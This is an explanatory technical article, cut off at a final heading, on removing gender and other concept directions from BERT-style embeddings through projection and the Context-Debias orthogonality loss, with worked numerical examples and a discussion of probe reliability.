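# Removing a concept direction from contextual embeddings by orthogonality-constrained fine-tuning, and what information is kept

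## Embeddings, concept directions and projection

In natural language processing, an embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a word or a longer piece of text. Language models compute with embeddings rather than with letters. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction among these vectors, with more female words further one way along it and more male words further the other way. Orthogonality-constrained fine-tuning retrains a model so that its vectors for certain words, such as "nurse", have no component along that direction and otherwise stay as they were. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) applied this to gender bias in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and in four related models. Its method, Context-Debias, builds on earlier, simpler work on single word vectors.

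### Static and contextual embeddings

Static embeddings, the older kind, give each word one vector, which stays the same in every sentence. The word2vec algorithm produced one widely used set from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The algorithm learns only from which words occur near each other, but words with related meanings get vectors that are close together, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" is nearly the same vector as "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

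A contextual embedding represents one occurrence of a word in a particular sentence. BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words ("Kosovar" becomes "ko", "-sov" and "-ar"), and looks up a static vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer computing a new vector for every token using information from the other tokens in the sentence. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The embedding of "nurse" therefore depends on both the sentence and the layer it is taken from.

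A contextual embedding carries the identity of its word along with a great deal of information about the surrounding sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word across many sentences in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. On average, the best single static vector accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, after a correction for the tendency of all the vectors to crowd into a narrow cone. The vectors for two occurrences of a word also grew less alike in the upper layers. Even so, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that a linear map could recover the original token from BERT's last layer 93% of the time.

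### Inner product, orthogonality and projection

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For e = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), e·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because v is a unit vector, meaning it has length 1, this inner product measures how far e extends in the direction of v. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at a right angle, when their inner product is zero.

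To remove the part of e that lies along v, subtract it:

e − (e·v)v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result is orthogonal to v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. This operation is a projection. Suppose that v is a gender direction, that e stands for "actress", and that "actor" has the vector (0.2, −1.4). The inner product of "actor" with v is −1, and subtracting −1 times v gives (0.8, −0.6), the same vector as for "actress". The two projected vectors are identical because the original vectors differed only along v. Projection would have preserved any difference orthogonal to v.

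Projecting out one direction removes one dimension, which is half of a two-dimensional space but leaves 299 dimensions of a 300-dimensional one. If a concept occupies several directions, one subtracts a term of the same form for each, provided the directions are orthogonal unit vectors. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a Python package of methods for reducing bias, implements this general form. Projection requires a concept direction, and the simplest choice for gender is the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he".

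### Linear probes and AUROC

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether an embedding carries a concept. The probe computes a score z·v + b from an embedding z (notation from Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*), and a high score suggests that the concept is present. Researchers fit v and b to labelled examples at one layer while keeping the model frozen. For instance, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used 5,000 examples with each concept and 5,000 without it, and set the threshold between "present" and "absent" halfway between the two groups' average scores.

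Accuracy depends on where one puts that threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, with a tie counting as half. If three examples with the concept score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.8 and −0.5, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

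A low AUROC can result from a weak probe even when the concept is present. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compares several linear probes on a vision model that recognises individual animals. A probe that used the difference between the average vectors of the two sexes never got above 0.77, while two probes with optimised directions did substantially better on the same vectors. One failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept has gone. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the concept. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), how easily probes could recover a linguistic property from BERT did not correlate with how much removing that property harmed BERT's word predictions. That comparison covered only six properties, but it shows that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a model relies on a property.

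### From projection to a trained loss

Bolukbasi and colleagues used projection to remove gender stereotypes from the Google News vectors. They took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", computed the difference within each pair, and found that a single direction explained most of the variation among these differences. They then subtracted the component along this direction from every gender-neutral word and rescaled the result to length 1. In a further step, they adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that any neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally far from both.

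Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words were neutral. They listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries, and treated the rest as neutral. To measure the effect, they generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked crowd-workers to rate them. A majority of raters judged 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the altered ones gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

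The same paper has a gentler variant, which matters here because later methods share its shape. It looks for a linear transformation T of the whole space that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term keeps the inner products between words close to their old values. The second pushes the neutral words towards orthogonality with the gender direction, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. With λ at 0.2, this variant removed fewer stereotypes than outright projection did.

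Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, objected to how Bolukbasi and colleagues had sorted the vocabulary, because a stereotyped word is not debiased if the classifier mistakes it for one that is gendered by definition. They instead used four classes: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words, and 166 stereotypical words, all names of professions. Debiasing should remove the association with men from "doctor" but may leave it in "beard".

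Their method trains an autoencoder, a pair of small neural networks. The encoder E turns each old vector into a new one of the same size, and the decoder tries to restore the old vector from the new. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

- two penalties on the errors of small networks that predict from the new vector how feminine or how masculine a word is, so that the feminine and masculine words keep their gender;
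- a reconstruction penalty, the squared distance between each old vector and the decoder's attempt to restore it;
- the sum of (v·E(w))² over all neutral and stereotypical words w, where v is the gender direction.

The last of these is an orthogonality loss, which reaches zero exactly when all those words are orthogonal to v. Projection imposes this condition by arithmetic, but training can leave it only partly met because the loss is balanced against other aims. The direction v is the average difference between the new vectors of masculine and feminine partners. Kaneko and Bollegala recomputed it after each pass through the data because the encoder keeps changing.

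The benefit of the loss itself is hard to see in the main results. In the test used, the word pair most similar to "he" and "she" should be a definitional pair ("waiter" and "waitress"), not a stereotyped one ("doctor" and "nurse").

| Vectors | Definitional pair chosen | Stereotyped pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Original (GloVe, a static embedding) | 80.2% | 10.9% |
| Projection as in Bolukbasi and colleagues | 84.1% | 9.5% |
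| Autoencoder without the gender penalties | 82.7% | 8.2% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 8.0% |

Nearly all of the fall in stereotyped choices came from simply passing the vectors through an autoencoder. The weights may help explain this, since the reconstruction penalty had a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.0001. The evidence for the trained method is stronger on 40 test items whose definitional pairs were not used in training. On those items, projection cut the share of definitional choices from 57.5% to 25%, while the full method raised it to 65%. The test is small, but the 16-item gap between the two methods is probably not noise.

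### Why projection does not carry over to contextual models

Static embeddings are stored in a table, which can be edited once to remove a concept direction. A contextual model has such a table only at its input and computes a word's later vectors anew for each sentence, but one can still insert a projection after each layer. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tried this with ELMo, which has three layers, in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. They averaged each word's vectors over a million sentences, found a clear gender direction in every layer, and subtracted it from all words. To measure bias, they trained a model to judge inferences and tested it on sentence pairs like "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. They recorded the probability the model gave to the answer "neutral", which would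 be 1 for an unbiased model.

| Where the projection acts | Before | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, all three layers | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| ELMo, first layer only | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| BERT, input vectors, at test time only | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| BERT, input vectors, in fine-tuning and at test time | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

Projecting out the gender direction at all layers of ELMo did no better than removing a random direction. It helped only when applied to the first layer, a static lookup, before ELMo computed the other two. The equivalent in BERT is the table of input token vectors, where projection helped only if it was in place while the model learned the inference task. This is plausibly because the later layers need to adapt to inputs without the gender component.

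The method failed for nationality and religion even at ELMo's first layer. The score for nationality fell from 0.698 to 0.624. Dev and colleagues guessed that the projection may have distorted the embeddings, or that the later layers may have brought the bias back from the context, but they did not test which was right.

*Amnesic Probing* shows that later layers can rebuild information removed from an earlier one. Its procedure trains a linear classifier for a property, projects away the directions the classifier uses, and repeats the cycle to remove what further classifiers find, which is more thorough than a single projection. The paper applied this procedure to parts of speech at one layer of BERT at a time, let the remaining layers run as usual, and trained new probes on them. These probes lost only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points of accuracy after removal at any of the first seven layers,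 but 16.57 to 46.39 points after removal in the second half of the network.

A projection removes only one set of directions at one layer. Everything else passes on, including the word's identity, from which the next layer can recompute the part of speech. The results with masked words fit this explanation, at least for the early layers. When the experimenters masked the word in the input and removed part of speech at the second layer, probes at later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, not far above the 31.76% from always guessing the most common class.

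Whether later layers recover an erased concept also affects the model's behavior. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) erased the distinction between singular and plural at various layers of BERT. When later layers did not recover it, BERT got worse at making verbs agree with their nouns, and its performance dropped more when more of the distinction was lost.

A projection at one layer leaves in place the weights that compute the concept, so later layers can compute it again. Editing those weights by hand is not realistic, because BERT-large has 340 million parameters in 24 layers and, as Kaneko and Bollegala observe, it is not obvious which of them are responsible for the bias of a particular word. The remaining option is to find the changes through training, if a model can learn to produce vectors that are orthogonal to the concept direction in every layer and for any sentence.

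## The orthogonality loss, step by step

Context-Debias finds those changes by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the weights of a model a little in the direction that lowers a number called the loss. Its loss is high when the embeddings of target words, such as "nurse", extend far along the vectors of attribute words, such as "she" and "he". The training never projects a vector, although Kaneko and Bollegala describe the method as removing bias "via an orthogonal projection".

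### The algorithm

For a given layer i, the procedure is:

1. Choose the attribute words, which define the concept, and the target words, which should not carry it.
2. Collect the sentences that contain each word.
3. Run the sentences of each attribute word a through the model and average the embeddings of a at layer i. The average is the attribute vector v_i(a).
4. Run the sentences of the target words through the model and adjust the weights to lower the orthogonality loss

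L_i = Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a (v_i(a)·E_i(t, x))²

E_i(t, x) is the contextual embedding of target word t in sentence x at layer i. The sum runs over every target word, every sentence that contains it and every attribute word. When the model splits a word into several tokens, Kaneko and Bollegala average the tokens' vectors.

Suppose "she" occurs in two sentences, with the embeddings (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) at some layer. Its attribute vector is the average of the two, (1, 0). If "nurse" has the embedding (3, 4) in another sentence, that sentence adds 3² = 9 to the loss. An embedding of (−3, 4) would also add 9, because squaring removes the sign.

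The loss is zero only if the embedding of every occurrence of every target word is orthogonal to every attribute vector. Each attribute vector is the average embedding of a word, not a difference such as "he" minus "she", and this affects what the loss removes. The vector is also the same for all sentences, so the method compares a contextual embedding with an effectively static one. Pluym (2023) counts this as a limitation in *Towards More Equitable NLP*, a master's thesis that extends the method to several biases at once.

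The sums give some words more weight than others. A profession that occurs in 1,000 sentences contributes a hundred times as many terms as one that occurs in ten. An attribute word contributes one vector however often it occurs, but a longer vector produces larger inner products and so has more weight.

### Words and sentences

For gender, Kaneko and Bollegala reused lists from their 2019 method for static embeddings. They took the feminine and masculine words as attribute words and the stereotyped professions as target words, and left out the list of neutral words. As a control, they drew target and attribute words at random from the combined lists. Training on these random words reduced bias somewhat in BERT but not effectively in the other four models (RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA), and they concluded that the choice of words matters.

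The sentences came from News-Commentary-v15, a corpus of news articles and opinion pieces published between 2007 and 2016. Kaneko and Bollegala extracted 11,023 sentences with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a stereotyped one. They excluded training sentences longer than 128 tokens and set aside 1,000 sentences of each type as development data. Averaging stops the nearly fourfold excess of masculine over feminine sentences from giving masculine words more weight in L_i, but the vectors of the feminine words are computed from fewer examples.

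Kaneko and Bollegala also excluded sentences with more than one attribute word or more than one target word. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues, 2022) reused the method with a stricter rule, keeping only sentences with exactly one listed word, whether attribute or target. This rule excludes "She is a nurse", which seems right because the nurse is a woman and an embedding that reflects this is accurate. In most of the remaining sentences, the embedding's gender information comes from the model rather than the text, although unlisted clues such as a first name can still be present.

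Training used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 sentences on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The paper does not give the number of passes through the data, but Ungless and colleagues found that the released code uses three.

The same loss works for other concepts once the word lists change. Ungless and colleagues used a psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence. Their attribute words were frequent terms for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence, 32 for each, and their target words were first names common among particular ethnic groups in the United States. Their loss adds a sum over the two dimensions, warmth and competence. African American names were very rare in the news corpus, so the researchers took sentences from Reddit, at least 24,000 for each attribute and target dimension.

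### One update by hand

Take one target embedding e and one attribute vector v, and suppose that training could change e directly. The loss is (v·e)², and v·e is the sum of the products v_j e_j. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry e_j is 2(v·e)v_j. The gradient, which collects these derivatives into a vector, is therefore 2(v·e)v. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of it, where η is the step size:

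e_new = e − 2η(v·e)v

Let v = (1, 0), e = (3, 4) and η = 0.1. The inner product is 3, the loss is 9 and the gradient is 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). The update gives

e_new = (3, 4) − 0.1 × (6, 0) = (2.4, 4)

and the loss falls to 2.4² = 5.76.

The second entry stays at 4 because the gradient has no component orthogonal to v. Another update gives (1.92, 4) and a loss of about 3.69. Each update multiplies the component along v by 0.8, so after ten updates the component is about 0.32, and it never reaches zero. A step size of 0.5 would give (0, 4) in one update, the same result as projection. With a step size above 1, each update would overshoot so far that the loss would grow.

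These thresholds hold when v has length 1. In general the factor is 1 − 2η‖v‖², so doubling the length of an attribute vector quadruples its gradient. With several attribute words, the gradients add up to 2Σ_a (v_a·e)v_a.

### What happens to other words

In a real model, training can change the embedding of "nurse" at layer 7 only by changing the weights, which also produce the embeddings of every other word.

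The simplest case is a single layer that multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W, so that e = Wx. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is 2(v·e)vxᵀ. After one update, the embedding of another word with the input vector y has changed by

−2η(v·e)(x·y)v

Suppose the input for "nurse" has length 1 and its inner product with the input for "hospital" is 0.5. The update above moves "nurse" by (−0.6, 0), as before, and also moves "hospital" by (−0.3, 0), even if "hospital" isn't on any list or in any training sentence. "She" would move too if its input resembled that of "nurse". Only a word whose input is orthogonal to x would not move.

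This spillover can usefully extend the change to professions missing from the list, but it can also remove gender from words that should keep it. With many layers, the effect is harder to predict and may not be along v, because a change in a low layer passes through every layer above it. Context-Debias therefore adds the preservation term, weighted 0.8 against 0.2 for the orthogonality loss.

### Three ways for the loss to fall

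The inner product of v and e equals ‖v‖‖e‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Training can lower the square of the inner product by rotating e away from v, shrinking e, or changing v. The table shows each change for the vectors from the worked update, along with the squared cosine, which depends only on the angle. The last row shows a change that lowers the squared cosine but not the squared inner product.

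| Change | v | e | (v·e)² | cos² φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 9 | 0.36 |
| e rotates | (1, 0) | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| e shrinks by half | (1, 0) | (1.5, 2) | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| v rotates | (0.8, −0.6) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| e grows at right angles to v | (1, 0) | (3, 40) | 9 | 0.006 |

Shrinking the embeddings lowers the loss without removing any information. If every embedding shrinks by half, the attribute vectors averaged from them do too, and the loss falls to a sixteenth of its value. A linear probe with doubled weights would still detect gender as well as before. Fine-tuning could shrink BERT's embeddings fairly easily, because each layer ends by normalising every vector and multiplying its entries by learned factors, which training can lower. The preservation term discourages this because it penalises any change to the embeddings, including changes in length.

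If v moves, the loss can reach zero while "nurse" stays exactly where it was and "she" changes instead. Whether this can happen depends on how one computes the attribute vectors during training, and there are at least three options:

- Compute them once from the original model and freeze them. They cannot move, but the fine-tuned model's own embeddings of "she" may drift away from them, in which case the loss enforces orthogonality to an outdated vector.
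- Recompute them from time to time and treat them as constants in between. The 2019 method did this with its gender direction, once per pass through the data. The loss then exerts no direct pull on v, although v can still drift because the words share weights.
- Recompute them at every update and let gradients pass through them. The gradient with respect to v is 2(v·e)e, so training pushes "she" away from "nurse" as well as "nurse" away from "she".

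In the third option, updating v can lower the loss faster than updating e. With v = (1, 0), e = (3, 4) and a step size of 0.01, one update to e alone lowers the loss from 9 to 8.64, while one update to v alone lowers it to 2.25. Each vector's gradient is proportional to the other vector, and e is five times as long as v, so v's gradient is five times as large.

Read literally, Kaneko and Bollegala's formula for v_i(a) means the third option, because it uses the weights being trained. They do not state how often they recomputed the vectors or whether they let gradients pass through them. A literal implementation would be very slow, since it would run more than 50,000 attribute sentences through the model for each batch of 32. It seems more likely that they held the vectors constant for a while, as in 2019. Anyone who reimplements the method has to make this choice, which could affect how much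 gender information the attribute words keep.

### A cosine version

Replacing the inner product with the cosine gives the loss

(v·e)² / (‖v‖²‖e‖²)

Shrinking e has no effect on this loss. With c for the cosine, its gradient with respect to e is

(2c/‖e‖) × (v/‖v‖ − c e/‖e‖)

For the vectors in the worked update, this gradient is about (0.154, −0.115), which is orthogonal to e, so a small update rotates e and hardly changes its length. The update also raises the second entry of e slightly above 4, whereas the inner-product version changes only the component along v. Long attribute vectors no longer have more weight in the loss than short ones.

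The cosine version can also be satisfied without removing the concept, as the last row of the table shows. If e grows at right angles to v, the angle approaches 90 degrees while the component along v remains 3, and a probe that reads this component would still work. Using the cosine also does not stop v from moving. To distinguish these cases, one could measure the inner product, the cosine and the length together, against attribute vectors from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

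Kaneko and Bollegala trained with the inner product but inspected the result with cosines. For each stereotyped word, they averaged its embeddings over all its sentences and computed the cosine with the feminine and the masculine attribute vectors. They then averaged over layers and divided by the same measure for gendered words, so that 0 means no gender information and 1 means as much as a gendered word has. In the original models, the stereotyped words were close to 1. After training, those in BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA shifted towards 0 as a group and kept roughly the same distribution. Kaneko and Bollegala regard ALBERT as debiased too much, because its words clustered around 0, and RoBERTa as debiased too little, because its words spread out between 0 and about 1.

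Shrinking alone cannot explain these shifts, because it leaves cosines unchanged. The plots do not show whether the target words rotated, the attribute vectors moved, or both.

### The six settings

The loss L_i applies to one layer, so one has to decide which layers to include. Kaneko and Bollegala tried the first layer, the last layer and all layers. They combined each choice with two versions of the loss, which makes six settings. The token-level version is the one above and penalises only the embedding of the target word. The sentence-level version penalises every word w in the sentence:

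Σ_t Σ_x Σ_{w in x} Σ_a (v_i(a)·E_i(w, x))²

For "The nurse opened the window", the token-level loss involves one embedding per layer and the sentence-level loss involves five.

The choice of layer determines which weights the loss can change. An embedding at layer 1 depends only on the input vectors and the first layer, so a loss there sends no gradient to the layers above. Those layers may rebuild gender from the context, much as later layers of BERT rebuilt parts of speech in *Amnesic Probing*. A loss at the last layer can change weights throughout the network, but it reaches zero once the final embeddings are orthogonal to the attribute vectors, whatever the middle layers contain. The all-layer setting sums L_i over the layers, each with its own attribute vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala favour it because they argue that models learn biases at every layer.

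They also favour the token-level version because computing the loss only on the target word updates that word more directly. In a 20-word sentence, the sentence-level loss has 20 terms for each attribute vector, and only one concerns "nurse". The other 19 push the shared weights towards making words like "opened" and "window" orthogonal to "she", although these words may carry no stereotype. The gradients from those 19 terms can outweigh or oppose the gradient from the "nurse" term.

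There is still some reason to apply the loss to whole sentences, because contextual models move information between words. A model could satisfy the token-level loss at one layer by keeping the gender of "nurse" in the embedding of a neighbouring word. Applying the token-level loss at all layers partly addresses this, since it would penalise the gender if a later layer copied it back to "nurse", but it does not penalise gender that stays in the neighbour's embedding.

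### Soft penalty and hard projection

This loss is a soft penalty, because it penalizes a component along v but does not guarantee its removal. A hard projection inserted in the network would instead remove that component from every embedding at some layer, for any input, before the next layer receives it.

A hard projection is simple and exact when no layers follow it. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) applies one to the embeddings of inanimate nouns, whose gender is almost entirely grammatical. The method estimates a gender direction from these nouns and subtracts each noun's component along it, which nearly eliminates the gap between the genders. The paper also includes a score for whether occupation words keep information about people's actual gender.

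A projection at a layer acts on every embedding there, including that of "she", unless the running system checks each word against a list. A soft penalty needs the lists only during training. Afterwards the model runs on ordinary text with no extra step, and ideally its weights have learned to treat "nurse" and "she" differently. This is not guaranteed, however. The training data contain about 33,000 target sentences, and the component along v may be larger in a new sentence or for an unlisted profession.

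The penalty also lets the rest of the network adapt, because the layers change together in small steps. When Dev and colleagues projected BERT's input vectors only at test time, the network could not adapt, and the projection did not help. A soft penalty also combines easily with other training objectives. *RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty on inner products with several bias directions to the usual language-modelling loss of DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on Reddit.

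Hard projection has an advantage over the orthogonality loss when the model is trained further. Once the loss is removed, training on a new task can move the embeddings back towards v. A projection that stays in the network continues to remove the component along v, however the weights change. For this reason, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) recommends keeping the projection at the input layer during later training. This is possible because a linear projection is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to the weights below.

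Pluym compared a soft penalty with two methods that learn projection matrices, using each to reduce several biases at once in BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. All three methods reduced bias, and the penalty gave the best balance between reducing bias and preserving language ability. However, the penalty acted on all hidden layers during training, while the projections acted only on the last hidden state of an already trained model. The penalty's advantage may therefore come from reaching more layers or from retraining the weights, rather than from being soft.

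## Choosing the direction to remove

An orthogonality loss compares embeddings with at least one vector, which researchers estimate in several ways. In the table, m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings with and without the concept, and d_i is the difference between the embeddings of a pair such as "he" and "she". The covariance matrix C describes how much each entry of the embeddings varies and which entries vary together.

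| Estimator | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-word averages | v_a = average embedding of the word a, one vector per word | everything about the word, including its gender |
| Difference of means | v = m₁ − m₀ | the average shift between the two groups |
| First principal component of pair differences | the unit vector u with the largest Σ_i (u·d_i)² | the direction along which pairs differ most |
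| Classifier weights | the v in a linear probe z·v + b; with least squares, v is proportional to C⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) | the direction that best tells the groups apart |
| Subspace | orthogonal unit vectors u_1 to u_k, with the loss Σ_j (u_j·e)² | several directions at once |

### What raw averages penalise

Context-Debias uses the attribute-word averages directly. Take one feminine and one masculine word with the averages v_f and v_m. Let μ be the midpoint of these vectors and g half their difference, so that

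v_f = μ + g and v_m = μ − g

The vector μ holds whatever the two words share. For "she" and "he", this includes being a pronoun, being singular and referring to a person. In the loss that Kaneko and Bollegala published, a target embedding e contributes

(v_f·e)² + (v_m·e)² = (μ·e + g·e)² + (μ·e − g·e)² = 2(μ·e)² + 2(g·e)²

If μ·e = 10 and g·e = 1, the loss is 11² + 9² = 202. The shared part contributes 200 and gender contributes 2, so about 99% of the loss is unrelated to gender.

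The gradient with respect to e is 4(μ·e)μ + 4(g·e)g. With the same numbers, the μ term is ten times as large as the g term if μ and g are equally long, and larger still if μ is longer. Training would therefore mainly make "nurse" less similar to both "she" and "he".

A longer list of attribute words does not solve the problem. For n words with the overall average μ, the loss is

Σ_a (v_a·e)² = n(μ·e)² + Σ_a ((v_a − μ)·e)²

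so the shared term grows with the list. The number of constraints grows too, with one for each v_a. If all 446 gendered words on the lists occurred in the corpus and had linearly independent vectors, zero loss would confine a profession's embedding to the remaining 322 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The small version of ELECTRA in the experiments has embeddings of only 256 numbers, where that many vectors could rule out everything except the zero vector. Training stops well short of this, partly because the preservation term resists it.

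The 99% comes from assumed numbers, and Kaneko and Bollegala do not report the two parts of the loss separately. Two indirect signs suggest that the shared part is large in real models. Ethayarajh found that contextual embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which gives most pairs of vectors a substantial inner product whatever the words mean. Also, before training, the stereotyped professions scored about as high as gendered words on Kaneko and Bollegala's cosine measure. "Plumber" probably doesn't carry as much gender as "he", but a word with a large component along μ scores high on this measure even if it has no gender. The lower scores after training could therefore partly reflect the loss of μ. Computing μ·e and g·e for each profession before and after training would show whether they do.

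Subtracting one average from the other avoids the problem, because v_m − v_f equals −2g and the loss becomes 4(g·e)², with no shared term. Kaneko and Bollegala's 2019 method for static embeddings already used such a difference, averaged over pairs. Using the raw averages may have one advantage, since the loss then also penalises aspects of gender that vary between pairs and cancel out in an average difference. But the same term also penalises differences between "queen" and "waitress" that have nothing to do with gender.

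### Average differences and principal components

For matched pairs, the difference of means is the average of the pair differences. It contains the concept and every other property that differs systematically between the groups. If the sentences about men in a news corpus concern politics more often than the sentences about women, the difference of means also includes a political component, and training removes it from the target words along with gender.

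*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the first principal component and the difference of means. The first principal component keeps only the dominant variation, which helps if the concept dominates but loses the concept if something else does, such as the length of the text. The difference of means keeps the concept but mixes it with other variation.

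Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on the hidden states of four language models reading correct and incorrect programs. They used each direction to pick the correct program out of four candidates. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the best setting for all four models used the difference of means and was right 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On HumanEval, the difference of means was also better on average, but the choice of method explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy. Because the study tested detection, it is weak evidence about which direction to remove.

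They also subtract the average from the pair differences before computing the principal component, which can remove the concept direction. For example, suppose three pairs have the differences (2, 0.5), (2, 0) and (2, −0.5). The difference of means is (2, 0), and without the subtraction the first principal component points the same way, along (1, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0.5), (0, 0) and (0, −0.5), whose first principal component is (0, 1), at a right angle to the difference of means. The subtraction has removed the part that all the pairs share, which is the best candidate for the concept. To avoid this, one can skip the subtraction or swap the two members of a random half of the pairs, which brings the average difference close to zero beforehand.

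### Detecting a concept and locating it

A linear probe's weight vector seems a natural choice, since training selects it to tell the two groups apart. But a good detector can be a poor direction to remove. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and the averages for feminine and masculine words differ by (1, 0). Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second entry carries no gender by itself, but it does carry noise that also affects the first. Subtracting part of the second entry cancels some of this noise and makes gender easier to read. The least-squares classifier therefore points along

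C⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8)

where C is the covariance within each group.

Now remove this direction by projection. Its squared length is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so the projection subtracts (1, −0.8)/1.64 = (0.61, −0.49) from the mean difference and leaves (0.39, 0.49). The length of the remainder is 0.62, so 62% of the mean difference is still there. If both groups follow normal distributions, one can also work out how well each direction detects gender and how well a new linear probe does after its removal:

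| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Mean difference left after removal | AUROC of a new probe after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Classifier weights, (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 62% | 0.63 |

The better detector is the worse direction to remove. Without the correlation, the two directions would coincide.

The distinction comes from research on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. But a decoder's weights can be large at sensors that record only noise. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix converts them into a map of where the signal is. In the example above, C(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along the difference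 of means. Brain researchers use this conversion routinely, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

Fel and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks. They show that projecting out a single direction removes all linear correlation with the concept only if that direction is the difference of means. Projecting out a classifier's weights removes only the coordinate that classifier uses, so another linear classifier can still recover the concept from what is left. The proof assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction.

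That assumption matters because classifiers can fail in a second way when the concept is correlated with a property worth keeping. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use such a property even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof is for the max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

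A small example shows the mechanism. Let the first entry of an embedding represent gender (positive for women) and the second represent profession (1 for a nurse, −1 for an engineer). There are four people:

| Person | Original embedding | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female engineer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

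The first entry identifies everyone's gender with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1)/√2 also identifies everyone's gender and has a larger margin, 1.41, because the two people nearest the first entry's boundary have the profession typical of their gender. A max-margin probe therefore uses profession as well as gender. Projecting out the probe's direction to remove gender gives the embeddings in the last column. This makes a fair classifier that reads only the second entry unfair. It gave both nurses the same score before the projection, but afterwards it gives the male nurse 2 and the female nurse 0.

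In this example the difference of means is (4, 0), which has no profession component because each group has one nurse and one engineer. If there were three nurses to every engineer among the women and the reverse among the men, the difference would be (3, 1) and would also mix the two properties. The difference of means is safe to use only if the properties one wants to keep are balanced across the groups.

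Repeating the projection with new probes does not repair the damage. Kumar and colleagues show that the mixing in the first step is irreversible and that enough further steps can destroy all the information in the embedding. In their experiments on natural language inference, sentiment and a synthetic task, repeated projection removed more of the useful features as the correlation between task and concept rose, until the task classifier did no better than chance. This also makes the results of *Amnesic Probing* harder to interpret, because it uses the same procedure. If a model gets worse at a task after a concept is removed, it may have relied on the concept, or the projection may have damaged other information.

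### Tests on bird photographs and on nouns

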